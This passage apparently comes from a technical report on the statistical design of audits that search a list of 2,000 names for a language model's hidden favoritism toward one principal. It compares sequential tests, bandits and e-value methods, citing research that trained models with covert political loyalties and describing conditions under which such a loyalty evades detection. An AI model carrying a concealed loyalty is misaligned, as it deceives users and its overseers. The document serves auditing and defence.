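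Each answer that is favorable instead of unfavorable multiplies the ratio by 1.5, so only eleven more favorable answers out of 600 make up for the whole difference in suspicion between a priority name and any other. People with quite different politics should therefore come to agree about a name with a high score, though they may still disagree about one near the threshold.

For an auditor who doesn't trust any one prior, Kline and Walters also offer a minimax rule, which minimizes the expected loss in the worst case consistent with the data. The rule led to more investigations than their fitted model did, because in the worst case the auditor overlooks a vast number of employers who discriminate modestly. But they needed a large dataset to narrow down the possible cases, and a search for one principal doesn't provide one.

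### From country to party to person

Auditors often suspect a group before they suspect anyone in particular. An auditor may wonder whether a model favors a certain country without knowing which of its politicians benefits. In hierarchical testing, the auditor first tests whole countries, then the parties within any flagged country, then the people within any flagged party.

Suppose the 2,000 names are politicians from 20 countries, with five parties per country and 20 people per party. To test a party, the auditor spreads the queries evenly over its members and compares the party's average rate with the ordinary rate. The table shows the total queries needed for 80% power if the auditor tests at only one level, with a 5% family-wise error rate and an effect of 10 points for every favored person.

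| Whom the model favors | Testing 20 countries | Testing 100 parties | Testing 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 politicians from one country | 6,700 | 43,000 | 1.2 million |
| All 20 members of one party | 166,000 | 43,000 | 1.2 million |
| One person | 67 million | 17 million | 1.2 million |

When favoritism covers a whole group, pooling greatly reduces the number of queries needed because every member's answers count toward the same test. Suppose the model favors one party. The auditor uses half of the error budget to test the parties, at 467 queries per party, and the other half to test the flagged party's 20 members, at 374 queries per member. If the auditor flags only that party, the whole search takes about 54,000 queries instead of 1.2 million.

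Pooling related names works badly when the model is loyal to one person. If the model favors a single politician by 10 points, the party's average rises by only 0.5 points and the country's by 0.1. An audit with 333 queries per country, enough to detect a loyalty to a whole country, would have a 0.28% chance of flagging the politician's country, compared with 0.25% for any other country. The search would almost always stop at the country level, before the auditor tested the politician's name.

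Lamerton and Roger found both patterns in the models they trained. One model's loyalty spread to similar politicians, but each of their three main models showed the loyalty in at most 1 of 100 conversations about someone else. An auditor can't know in advance which pattern to expect, so it is risky to test individuals only if their country is flagged first.

A safer approach is to collect 600 queries per person and then average the same answers by party and by country. The averaging itself requires no extra queries. Each party's average uses 12,000 answers, enough to detect party-wide favoritism of about 2 points, which would be too small to detect in any one member's score. However, the auditor has to split the allowed error rate between the individual and group tests. If half goes to the individual tests, each person needs about 639 queries instead of 600. An auditor who wants to control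 the false discovery rate can use Barber and Ramdas's p-filter, which controls it for individuals and groups at once. *A unified treatment of multiple testing with prior knowledge using the p-filter* (2017) extends this method.

In a group test, averaging over a party's members reduces the effect of quirks in individual names, but not the effect of a model's ordinary bias for or against the whole party. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) ran what amounts to a swap test on parties in the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. It asked models to vote on parliamentary motions and changed only the party named as the proposer. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, was strongly biased against right-wing parties in all three countries. Biases in favor of parties were generally small to moderate. But if an auditor compares each party with the average,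 a bias against some parties makes the rest look favored.

A test of countries could likewise flag several rich ones because of the ordinary biases that Elbouanani and colleagues measured, even if the model has no hidden loyalty. Groups therefore need the same comparison with a reference model as individual names do.

### Testing the whole list at once

An auditor can also pool the whole list into a single test of whether the model favors anyone on it. This test would not identify who is favored, but if it takes few resources, the auditor could use it to decide whether a full search is worthwhile.

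The auditor can combine the scores in several ways. He can look at the largest z-value, which is the same as a Bonferroni test. He can also add up the squares of all 2,000 z-values. If the model favors nobody, this sum averages 2,000 with a standard deviation of about 63, and he concludes that something is wrong if it exceeds about 2,105. The table compares these tests with what is needed to name the favored candidates.

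| Favored names, 10 points each | Queries per name: largest score | Queries per name: sum of squares | Queries per name to flag 80% of them with BH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | about 4,100 | 600 |
| 20 | 173 | 203 | 437 |
| 100 | 91 | 41 | 343 |

If the model favors 100 names, the sum of squares detects this with 41 queries per name, about an eighth of the number needed to identify most of them. A single favored name changes the sum too little to be detected, as is also true of the list's average.

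In *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, Donoho and Jin (2004) studied a test for cases in between. It goes back to the statistician John Tukey, who told his students about a psychologist who was proud of finding 11 significant results in 250 tests at the 5% level, when chance alone would have produced 12.5 on average. Tukey suggested comparing the number of significant results with the number expected by chance. With 2,000 names, an auditor expects 100 p-values below 0.05 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 9.7. Finding 120 would be an excess of just over two standard deviations, which Tukey would have taken as a sign that chance did not explain all of them.

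Donoho and Jin's higher criticism statistic makes this comparison at every significance level α up to some maximum and keeps the largest result:

HC = max over α of √N × (share of p-values at or below α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

It can therefore detect an excess of moderately high scores even if no single score stands out. The auditor should find the cutoff by simulating lists with no favored names, because the formula Donoho and Jin give for very long lists is only a rough guide for a list of 2,000.

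They also describe how strong the favoritism must be for any test to detect it. Suppose the model favors a share N^(−β) of the names, and each favored name has an average z-value of √(2r ln N). As the list gets longer, detection becomes almost certain if r is above the following boundary and impossible if r is below it:

r = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4

r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

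Higher criticism succeeds everywhere above this boundary, and the auditor does not need to know β or r to use it. A test based on the largest score has the second formula as its boundary for every β, so it matches higher criticism when β is above 3/4 but does worse when β is lower. On a list of 2,000 names, β = 3/4 corresponds to about 7 favored names and β = 1/2 to about 45. Higher criticism should therefore be most useful when the model is loyal to a small group of about this size, such as a cabinet or a company's board.

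The boundary describes very long lists and is a poor guide to the number of queries needed. For one case above the boundary, Donoho and Jin calculated that even with ten billion tests, the expected signal would be smaller than the typical cutoff. The later review *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) covers extensions to effects of unequal size, which are more realistic for a model that favors a party leader more than the party's backbenchers.

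For a single favored name, β is 1 and the boundary is r = 1, so the name's average z-value has to be near √(2 ln N) to be detectable, or about 3.9 for 2,000 names. The chance that an innocent name's z-value exceeds z is roughly e^(−z²/2), so among N names about one might also get as high as √(2 ln N). (This approximation is slightly high, and the top innocent z-value on a list of 2,000 is typically about 3.4.) A favored name that scores high enough to be detected is therefore usually at or near the top of the list, so detecting that the model favors someone is hardly easier than finding out whom.

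In the running example, reaching an average z-value of 3.9 takes 380 queries per name, and with that many queries the Bonferroni test already identifies the principal 44% of the time. Higher criticism can't improve much on this. Donoho and Jin recommend a modified version that skips p-values below 1/N because they make the statistic erratic, but this version would ignore almost all the evidence from a single favored name.

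Ordinary differences between names also make whole-list tests hard to interpret. If these differences have a standard deviation of 3 points, the sum of squares at 600 queries per name averages about 6,300, far above the cutoff of 2,105. Even at 41 queries per name, it exceeds the cutoff more than 99% of the time. The test would come out positive for favoritism in nearly every model unless the auditor first subtracts the effects found in a reference model and allows for the differences that remain.

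## Concentrating queries on suspicious names

An audit that sends 600 queries for each of 2,000 names uses all but 600 of its 1.2 million queries on names the model doesn't favor. After 150 queries per name, about half of these names have a favorable rate below 50%, and the favored name would score that low less than 1% of the time. Sending another 450 queries for each of the low-scoring names takes about 450,000 queries and hardly improves the chance of finding the principal.

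In an adaptive design, the auditor uses early results to choose which names to query later. Unless otherwise noted, the calculations here assume that ordinary names have no effects of their own, that every query uses a fresh prompt, and that the auditor wants a family-wise error rate of 5%.

### Two stages

In the simplest adaptive design, the auditor sends 150 queries for each of the 2,000 names, keeps the 200 highest scorers, and sends 600 fresh queries for each of those. The final test uses only the fresh answers. The first stage takes 300,000 queries and the second 120,000, for a total of 420,000 instead of 1.2 million.

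A name survives the first stage if it scores at least about 1.28 standard errors above 50%. With 150 queries, the favored name averages 2.45 standard errors above 50%, so it survives 88% of the time. In the second stage, the auditor corrects for only 200 names, which lowers the Bonferroni multiplier from 4.06 to 3.48. With 600 queries, the power of this stage is 92%. The overall power is 0.88 × 0.92, or about 81%.

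In this design, the first stage drops the favored name 12% of the time, so the audit can't find the principal more than 88% of the time, however many queries the surviving names get. The table shows the favored name's chance of surviving the first stage, which is the highest power the whole audit can reach.

| First-stage queries per name | Keep the top tenth | Keep the top quarter | Keep the top half |
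|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55% | 77% | 92% |
| 100 | 76% | 91% | 98% |
| 150 | 88% | 96% | 99% |
| 200 | 94% | 98% | nearly 100% |

An auditor who sends 100 queries per name and keeps the top tenth of names can never reach 80% power. Keeping the top quarter makes 80% power possible but leaves 500 names to test, so the audit needs about 500,000 queries.

Geneticists have long used two-stage designs to search the genome for markers of disease. *Improved Minimum Cost and Maximum Power Two Stage Genome-Wide Association Study Designs* describes studies of schizophrenia, type 2 diabetes and breast cancer that tested every marker on part of the sample, then followed up the promising ones with a more expensive laboratory method. An auditor could similarly start with short questions that need no grader and save long, realistic scenarios for the names that look suspicious. The best split between the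 stages depends partly on the size of the effects and the relative cost of each stage, according to *Marker selection for whole-genome association studies with two-stage designs*.

Pan, Li and colleagues (2011) point out in *Robust joint analysis allowing for model uncertainty in two-stage genetic association studies* that discarding the first-stage answers wastes some evidence. The auditor can pool both stages if he corrects for the whole original list. *Two-stage analyses of sequence variants in association with quantitative traits* does this with a Bonferroni correction for all 3,205 genes in its first stage. In the running example, pooling raises power only from 81% to 83%. If the auditor pooled the answers but corrected for just the 200 survivors, the family-wise error rate would be about 28%, because the survivors' first-stage scores are partly due to luck. Auditors who would rather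 control the false discovery rate can use the procedures for pooled data in *False discovery rate control in two-stage designs* (Zehetmayer and Posch, 2012).

*Two-stage penalized regression screening to detect biomarker-treatment interactions in randomized clinical trials* describes an alternative that avoids the limit on power by testing every candidate in the second stage. The first-stage ranking sets the thresholds. The top B candidates share half of the error budget, the next 2B share a quarter, and so on. But this saves an auditor few queries, because every name still needs second-stage answers.

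### Wald's sequential test

In a two-stage design, the auditor checks the results once before the end. In the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the auditor checks them after every answer. For each name, the test compares the hypothesis that the favorable rate is exactly 50% with the hypothesis that it is exactly 60%.

The auditor keeps a running version of the likelihood ratio described earlier, here called Λ. It starts at 1, and each answer changes it as follows:

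favorable answer: multiply Λ by 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2

unfavorable answer: multiply Λ by 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

The auditor flags the name when Λ reaches an upper boundary B, drops it when Λ falls to a lower boundary A, and otherwise sends another query. If α is the acceptable chance of flagging an innocent name and β the acceptable chance of dropping the favored one, Wald's boundaries are

B = (1 − β) / α = 0.8 / 0.000025 = 32,000

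A = β / (1 − α) = 0.2 / 0.999975 ≈ 0.2

The formula for B follows from the meaning of the ratio. Any series of answers that ends with Λ at 32,000 is 32,000 times as likely for the favored name as for an innocent one. The favored name reaches B 80% of the time, so an innocent name reaches it with probability 0.8 / 32,000, which is the 0.000025 that Bonferroni requires. The same reasoning gives A.

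The boundary for dropping a name is much closer to the start than the boundary for flagging one. Eight unfavorable answers in a row are enough to drop a name, while flagging one takes at least 57 favorable answers.

The expected number of queries comes from the logarithm of Λ, which changes by a fixed amount with each answer. For an innocent name it falls by 0.0204 per query on average, and for the favored name it rises by 0.0201. Wald showed that the average step multiplied by the average number of queries equals the average final value. An innocent name almost always ends at A, whose logarithm is −1.61. The favored name ends at B, whose logarithm is 10.37, in 80% of audits and at A in the rest. This gives

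innocent name: −1.61 / −0.0204 ≈ 79 queries

favored name: (0.8 × 10.37 − 0.2 × 1.61) / 0.0201 ≈ 400 queries

The whole list takes about 158,000 queries, roughly an eighth of what the single-stage audit needs.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer queries on average than the sequential probability ratio test, whichever of the two claims is true. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* reports that it often needs at least 50% fewer queries than a fixed sample. The reduction is larger here because the auditor accepts a 20% chance of missing the principal but only a tiny chance of flagging any given innocent name. Dropping a name therefore takes much less evidence than flagging one, and the auditor drops nearly every name.

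A longer list barely changes the number of queries per name, because Bonferroni's correction raises only the upper boundary, which innocent names rarely approach. With 20,000 candidates, an innocent name would still take 79 queries, for a total of about 1.6 million instead of 14.6 million.

Increasing power also takes relatively few extra queries. Lowering β from 20% to 5% raises the average for an innocent name to 147 queries, so the audit reaches 95% power with about 293,000 queries. An auditor who wants that power only for the 25 high-priority names can give those names their own lower boundary, which adds about 1,700 queries.

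### What Wald's figures assume

The calculation assumes that the auditor knows the ordinary rate and knows the effect is exactly 10 points, that the prompts are independent, and that Λ lands exactly on a boundary when the test stops.

Λ usually jumps slightly past the boundary, which is called overshoot. This adds a few queries per name and means that Wald's boundaries don't strictly guarantee the intended error rates, as Fischer and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*. The chance of flagging an innocent name can be as high as α/(1 − β), which in the running example would allow a family-wise error rate of 6.25%. Setting B to 1/α and A to β guarantees both rates. Here this raises B from 32,000 to 40,000, leaves A practically unchanged, and adds only about nine queries for the favored name, so there is little reason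 to keep Wald's boundaries. Fischer and Ramdas also show how to increase the weight of each answer to make up for the evidence lost in overshoot. The resulting test never stops later than the one with the guaranteed boundaries.

Checking after every answer may be impractical when thousands of queries run in parallel. If the auditor checks only after every 20 queries, the average number of queries per innocent name rises from 79 to about 105, for a total of roughly 210,000 across the list.

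The ordinary rate is harder to estimate in a sequential audit than in a fixed one. If every name gets the prompts in the same order, the auditor tests hundreds of names on the early prompts but only a handful on the 400th. Those few are also the names that have scored highest so far, so they make poor controls. The auditor can solve this by choosing, say, 50 names at random and running every prompt on them regardless of their scores. With 600 prompts, this takes at most 30,000 extra queries. It also guards against changes in the model during the audit, provided that the auditor queries the controls at the same time as the other remaining names.

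### Repeatedly dropping the lower half

Wald's test requires an assumed effect size. *Distilled Sensing* (Haupt, Castro and Nowak, 2010) describes a method that decides which names to drop without one. The method measures every candidate crudely, drops those that score below the ordinary rate, measures the rest again, and repeats. Each round removes about half of the names that aren't favored, while a favored name is likely to remain.

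They recommend giving each round three quarters of the previous round's budget, except that the last round gets as much as the first. Since the number of names halves each round, the number of queries per name still grows. Their rule for the number of rounds gives five for a list of 2,000 names. In the running example, the auditor would send 43 queries per name in the first round, then about 65, 97, 145 and 688 per remaining name in the next four. About 125 names would be left in the last round. This takes about 321,000 queries in total, and the power is 80% if he tests those 125 names on their last-round answers with a Bonferroni correction.

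Haupt and colleagues focused mainly on what happens as lists get longer. With a fixed design, the smallest effect that an auditor can locate grows with √(log N), as in Donoho and Jin's results. With distilled sensing, an effect that grows arbitrarily slowly with N is enough. They estimate a saving of roughly a factor of log N, or about 10 for a search of 20,000 genes. On the list of 2,000 names, where log N is 7.6, the actual saving is a factor of about four.

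They also ran simulations with 128 real effects among 16,384 candidates. When each effect had a squared signal-to-noise ratio of 8, distilled sensing did very well and a fixed design did poorly. Both worked at a ratio of 20. For an effect of 10 points, these ratios correspond to averages of 200 and 500 queries per name.

The theorem does not cover a single favored name, however, because it requires the number of real effects to grow with the length of the list, though this growth can be extremely slow. Losing a few real effects matters little when there are many, but an auditor looking for one principal finds nothing if that name is dropped after an unlucky round. The survival probabilities therefore matter more to the auditor than the limit.

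Malloy and Nowak (2012), in *Sequential Testing for Sparse Recovery*, worked out how many queries per name it takes to identify all the favored names without error. If s of the n names are favored, the average number has to grow at least as fast as

fixed design: log n / D

adaptive design: log s / D

Here D is the average evidence per query, measured by the change in the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and is about 0.02 in the running example. (It differs slightly between the two formulas, depending on the kind of name queried.) The second formula does not depend on the length of the list, for the same reason as in Wald's test. It still depends on the number of favored names, s, because the more there are, the smaller the chance of dropping any particular one must be for the auditor to find them all. For a single principal, log s is zero and the number of queries per name is constant.

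A set of parallel Wald tests achieves the adaptive limit. So does Malloy and Nowak's own method, sequential thresholding, which does not require the auditor to know the effect size. Its simplest version resembles distilled sensing but uses the same number of queries per name in every round and continues until almost certainly no innocent names remain. The auditor then flags the remaining names. In the running example, this takes 16 rounds of 121 queries per remaining name, or about 485,000 queries in total. Malloy and Nowak compare the method to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, in which researchers measure the energy at a given star and frequency up to five times and move on as soon as one measurement falls below a threshold.

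Little room remains for better methods. *Adaptive sensing performance lower bounds for sparse signal detection and support estimation* (2012) derives limits that apply to any adaptive procedure and shows that distilled sensing nearly reaches the limit for detecting whether any effects exist.

### Bandit algorithms

Computer scientists call this allocation problem the multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who has to divide his plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each name in an audit corresponds to one of the machines.

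Successive halving is the bandit method closest to distilled sensing. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) uses it to choose settings for a language model. Its pseudocode divides the budget equally among the rounds and keeps the better half of the options after each one, so each remaining option gets twice as many questions in the next round. Scores accumulate over rounds. With 2,000 names there are 11 rounds, so a budget of 440,000 queries allows only 20 per name in the first. The favored name has a 19% chance of finishing in the lower half of that round, and it could also be dropped in a later round. A search for one name works better when the first round gets a larger share of the budget, as it does in distilled sensing.

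Successive halving always produces a winner, even when the model favors nobody, so the auditor still has to test the winner on fresh queries.

Suspicion can help here too. *Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) gives a budget large enough for successive halving to find a near-best option. The budget is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the best option and its rivals. It falls if the user's initial guesses ranked the best option above the others and rises if they ranked it below.

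Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms keep every name under consideration. They compute an optimistic estimate for each name, equal to its score plus a margin that shrinks as the name gets more queries. The next query goes to the name with the highest estimate. A name can rank first because it scores well or because the auditor knows little about it. If the favored name scores badly at first, it gets more queries once the other names' estimates have fallen below its own.

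Jamieson and Jain (2018), in *A Bandit Approach to Multiple Testing with False Discovery Control*, combined this rule with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. In their method, φ(n, x) is a margin wide enough that, with a probability of at least 1 − x, a name's score stays within it of the true rate at every number of queries n. In the audit's terms, the version that controls the false discovery rate is:

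```
query every name once
flagged = no names
repeat until the budget runs out:
    for each unflagged name i:
        upper[i] = score[i] + φ(queries[i], δ)
    send one query for the unflagged name with the highest upper[i]
    for each name i:
        p[i] = smallest x for which
               score[i] − φ(queries[i], x) ≥ ordinary rate
    flagged = names that BH selects from the p-values at level δ
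```

Because the margin holds at every n, these p-values remain valid however often the auditor looks at them. False discovery control therefore doesn't depend on which names the algorithm queries. The proof requires running BH at a stricter level than δ, but Jamieson and Jain recommend δ itself and think the stricter level mostly reflects a limitation of the proof.

If k of n names have an effect of Δ, the number of queries their method needs to find most of them grows as n/Δ², ignoring very slowly growing factors. Equal allocation needs at least n/Δ² × log(n/k). In simulations, their method used at most about a third as many queries as equal allocation. It also beat a method that only stopped sampling names once BH had flagged them.

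In the running example, the algorithm would flag the favored name after about 320,000 queries, according to a rough calculation using the margin from their experiments. That is about twice as many as Wald's test needs, partly because the method doesn't assume a 10-point effect and never rules out a name.

Unlike Wald's test, this method can't show that the model doesn't favor a name. The model might favor someone by an arbitrarily small amount, and no finite number of queries would rule that out. An auditor who stops without flagging a name can only report that any undetected effects are probably smaller than a certain size, which depends on how many queries each name received.

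### Comparing the query budgets

The table compares designs that all have a 5% family-wise error rate and aim for 80% power against an effect of 10 points. The last two columns show how the same designs perform if the true effect is smaller.

| Design | Queries in all | Power at 10 points | Power at 7 points | Power at 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 queries for every name | 1,200,000 | 80% | 27% | 5% |
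| Simple sequential thresholding | 485,000 | 80% | 36% | 10% |
| Two stages | 420,000 | 81% | 32% | 7% |
| Distilled sensing | 321,000 | 80% | 39% | 10% |
| Wald's test | 158,000 | 80% | 48% | 13% |

The two-stage design saves three quarters as many queries as Wald's test, and the auditor has to stop and look at the results only once. It is a sensible choice for an auditor who has to write prompts in batches or run expensive scenarios. Wald's test is better when queries are automated and there are plenty of prompts.

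### Adaptive testing of language models

Researchers have begun to use these methods on language models, though mostly to find good models or settings. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (2026) looks for the best combination of model, prompting technique and temperature. It gives each combination an index that accounts for the cost of further testing and determines when to stop. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (2026) compares successive halving, UCB and several other bandit methods for finding strong models in public collections. In both cases, a choice that is nearly the best is almost as useful as the best one, which is not true in an audit, where the name in second place is usually innocent.

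*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) is a closer match to the audit problem. It tests whether a service that resells access to a model has secretly replaced it. When a substitute supplied 30% of the answers, a sequential test based on betting against the null hypothesis stopped after an average of about 28 queries for a different-sized model of the same family, and about 68 for a distinct model. It detected both more than 99% of the time. With full substitution, it needed about 8 and 17 queries, respectively. But when the two sources differed only in temperature, the test detected the difference in about 1% of runs of up to 200 queries. An auditor searching for a weak loyalty should therefore expect many inconclusive results. These stopping times are also for a single suspect tested at the 5% level, so an auditor searching 2,000 names would need more evidence before flagging one.

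*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) compared adaptive rules for choosing prompts with a baseline that cycles through the prompts in order. The adaptive rules reached the same accuracy with a smaller budget. One was Thompson sampling, which draws a random value for each option from the current beliefs about it and picks the option with the best draw. But according to the paper, if prompts are chosen adaptively for each of two systems separately, part of the measured difference between the systems comes from the choice of prompts. The same would happen in a swap test if a finance minister got mostly lenient prompts and his peers got strict ones. An auditor should therefore adapt which names get more queries, but send all names the same prompts in the same order.

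*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) tried several rules for finding serious failures on a limited budget. It recommends Thompson sampling that uses information about each test when the budget is small relative to the number of available tests. When the budget is about as large as that number, it finds that nearly any adaptive rule works. It also suggests that related tests probably share failures, which a hierarchical method could exploit. Similarly, if one minister scores high in an audit, the auditor could spend some extra queries on the rest of the cabinet.

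Adaptive allocation can also reduce the amount of grading needed. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) describes a method that requests more grades for answers that a language-model judge scores inconsistently. The method estimated scores more accurately than equal allocation on two datasets. It would help little in choosing which names to query, because yes-or-no answers have almost the same variance for any name with a favorable rate near 50%.

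### When the effect is smaller than assumed

If the true effect is 5 points instead of 10, Wald's test has only a 13% chance of flagging the favored name. This is still better than the 5% chance in the single-stage audit, but the test also becomes slow. At about 5 points, the logarithm of Λ has no tendency to rise or fall, so the test continues until random variation carries the logarithm to a boundary. With the boundaries in the running example, this takes about 410 queries on average. Malloy and Nowak describe the same problem when the assumed effect is twice the true one and note that the wait can become arbitrarily long. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that for effects between the two claims, Wald's test can need more queries on average than a fixed design.

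Assuming a smaller effect from the start is safer. If the auditor compares 50% with 55%, an innocent name takes about 320 queries and the whole list about 640,000. The test then has 80% power at 5 points and about 99% at 10, and it uses roughly half as many queries as the single-stage audit designed for 10 points. A single-stage audit with 80% power at 5 points would need about 4.8 million queries.

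### When innocent names have effects too

Adaptive designs concentrate queries on high-scoring names, including those the model rates highly for ordinary reasons. Suppose the effects of innocent names have a standard deviation of 3 points, as assumed earlier. The favored name's chance of surviving the first of the two stages falls from 88% to about 80%, because more innocent names score high enough to displace it. Wald's test flags about 40 innocent names, compared with 22 in the single-stage audit, and the total rises to about 240,000 queries.

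Requiring a minimum effect helps, and it takes far fewer queries in a sequential audit than in a fixed one. If the auditor sets a 4-point minimum by comparing 54% with 60%, Wald's test takes about 270,000 queries and flags about nine innocent names. The fixed design with the same minimum took 3.3 million queries and flagged about six. The favored name now needs nearly 1,100 queries on average, but most of the other names still drop out early.

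### When early prompts miss the loyalty

A loyalty that doesn't show in the first prompts is the most serious danger for these designs. Lamerton and Roger ran one audit under conditions in which their model seldom acted on its loyalty, and the favored politician did not stand out from the alternatives. If that happened in the first stage of the two-stage design, the principal would have the same 10% chance as an ordinary name of reaching the second stage, and the overall power would fall to about 9%. Even if the early prompts brought out half of the effect, the power would be only about 44%.

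Wald's test can go wrong even faster, because it drops roughly half of the innocent names within about 50 queries. If the first 50 prompts are about job references but the loyalty is about sanctions, the auditor probably has an even chance of dropping the principal before asking any relevant question.

The auditor can reduce this risk by testing every name on a range of topics early on and by setting a minimum number of queries before dropping any name. Using quick, artificial questions in the first stage increases the risk if the loyalty shows only in realistic scenarios. A UCB algorithm may return to a neglected name later, but this helps only if the later prompts are better at revealing the loyalty than the early ones.

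### When the survivors run out of prompts

The two-stage design needs 750 different prompts, 150 for the first stage and 600 for the second. Wald's test needs about 400 for the favored name on average, and considerably more in some audits. An auditor with only a few prompts may be tempted to reuse them for the surviving names.

Suppose the auditor has 30 prompts and a name's effect varies across prompts by 10 points, as in the earlier example. He sends each prompt 5 times in the first stage and 20 times in the second. Names survive the first stage partly because they happen to do well on these 30 prompts, and they do well on them again in the second. If the auditor treats the 600 second-stage answers for each name as independent, he will flag two or three innocent names on average instead of 0.05. Testing the survivors on even a small set of held-out prompts would be a better check than repeating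 the old ones many more times.

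## Valid error rates when results steer the audit

In the adaptive designs so far, the auditor follows a rule fixed before the first query. A real auditor may read the results every evening and decide what to do next, or let a language model decide for him. Ordinary p-values don't remain valid when the next step is chosen this way.

### Repeated looks at an ordinary test

A 5% test has a 5% false-flag rate only if the auditor applies it once, after a number of queries chosen in advance. If he tests after every hundred queries and stops as soon as the p-value drops below 5%, each test is another chance to flag an innocent name. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* gives the classic figures, which Peter Armitage and colleagues published in 1969. With equally spaced tests at a nominal 5% level, the false-flag rate is 14.2% after five tests, 37.4% after 100 and 53% after 1,000.

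Five independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 23% of the time. Five repeated looks raise the error rate less because each look reuses the earlier answers, but the rate keeps growing with every further look. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an auditor who never stops looking is certain to eventually flag a name the model doesn't favor.

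A strict threshold suffers too. If the auditor compares each of the 2,000 names with Bonferroni's threshold after every query, up to 600 queries, the family-wise error rate rises from 5% to more than half. (This is a rough calculation for the running example.)

Medical researchers correct for planned looks at the data by using a stricter threshold at each look. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes the two-page note that made this method accessible to doctors. McPherson showed that ten looks raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, and that a threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. The crudest version for an audit divides each name's threshold of 0.000025 by a further ten. The last look then has to come at about 731 queries instead of 600.

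More flexible versions let researchers change the number and timing of looks during a study. But according to the textbook chapter, the decision to look must not depend on the data collected so far, so these versions don't cover an auditor who looks again because a name has started to seem suspicious.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

Another approach replaces the p-value with the wealth of an imaginary gambler. For each name, the gambler starts with $1 and bets that the model's next answer will be favorable. The odds are set so that the gambler neither gains nor loses on average if the model treats the name like any other. A large gain is therefore strong evidence against the null hypothesis.

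For a yes-or-no outcome, let Y be 1 for a favorable answer and 0 otherwise, and let p₀ be the favorable rate for ordinary names. After each answer,

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (Y − p₀)]

The auditor chooses λ, the size of the bet, before seeing the answer. It must lie between 0 and 1/p₀ so that the wealth can't become negative. In the running example, p₀ is 0.5, so λ = 0.4 gives multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8, the same as in Wald's test. This bet makes the wealth grow fastest for a name with a 60% favorable rate.

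The gambler's wealth is an e-value, a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. This holds no matter when the gambler stops, because no stopping rule can make a fair game profitable on average.

Ville's inequality turns this into an error rate. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching $40,000. If that happened more often than once in 40,000 games, the average final wealth would exceed $1, which a fair game doesn't allow. The limit covers all the looks together, however many there are and whatever prompted them.

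An auditor who wants a 5% family-wise error rate for 2,000 names can therefore flag any name whose wealth reaches 2,000/0.05, or $40,000. The logarithm of the favored name's wealth grows by about 0.0201 per query on average, the rate given for Wald's test. The logarithm of 40,000 is 10.6, so reaching it takes about 526 queries at that rate. By then a typical innocent name's dollar has shrunk to about $0.00002.

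### How much to bet

The auditor rarely knows how large the effect is. A bet sized for a 10-point effect is too aggressive for a 5-point effect, because the losses cancel the gains. The table shows how many queries it takes to reach $40,000 at the average growth rate.

| Bet | Effect of 10 points | Effect of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.4 | 526 | no growth |
| λ = 0.2 | 704 | about 2,100 |
| Half a dollar on each | about 560 | about 2,250 |

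Splitting the dollar works because the average of e-values is always an e-value. The auditor ends with at least half the wealth he would have had by putting the whole dollar on the better bet, and making up that loss takes only about 34 extra queries at an effect of 10 points. He cannot validly run both bets and report only the one that did better.

The auditor must also know the ordinary rate quite precisely. If the true rate is 51% but he assumes 50%, the wealth from betting on an innocent name grows by 0.4% per bet on average, and its expected value rises from $1 to about $11 over 600 queries. The guaranteed limit on the family-wise error rate rises by the same factor, from 5% to about 55%.

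The auditor can avoid assuming a value for p₀ by also sending each prompt with a control name and using the control's answer in place of p₀. The wealth then changes only when the two answers differ. If the answers are independent, detecting a 10-point effect takes about 1,050 pairs.

Ordinary differences between names can also increase the gambler's wealth. To allow a tolerance Δ for them, as in the minimum-effect test, the auditor bets on Y − p₀ − Δ. With a tolerance of 4 points and the best bet for a 10-point effect, the auditor needs about 1,450 queries on the favored name to detect it.

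### The e-BH procedure

An auditor who wants to control the false discovery rate can use the counterpart of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values, called e-BH. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, introduced it. With N names and a tolerable rate q, the auditor

1. sorts the e-values from largest to smallest,
2. compares the e-value at each rank r with N / (q × r),
3. finds the largest rank that meets its threshold, and
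4. flags that name and every name ranked above it.

For example, suppose that the five highest e-values among 2,000 names are as follows, with q at 5%. (The values are invented.)

| Rank | e-value | Threshold | Meets it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90,000 | 40,000 | yes |
| 2 | 15,000 | 20,000 | no |
| 3 | 14,000 | 13,333 | yes |
| 4 | 11,000 | 10,000 | yes |
| 5 | 300 | 8,000 | no |

If no later name meets its threshold, the auditor flags the first four, including the second, just as in BH.

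If e-BH flags r names, each innocent name among them adds 1/r to the false share. Each flagged name has an e-value of at least N / (q × r), so 1/r is at most q/N times its e-value. The false share therefore can't exceed q/N times the sum of all the innocent names' e-values. Each of those e-values has an expected value of at most 1, and there are at most N of them, which proves that the expected false share is at most q.

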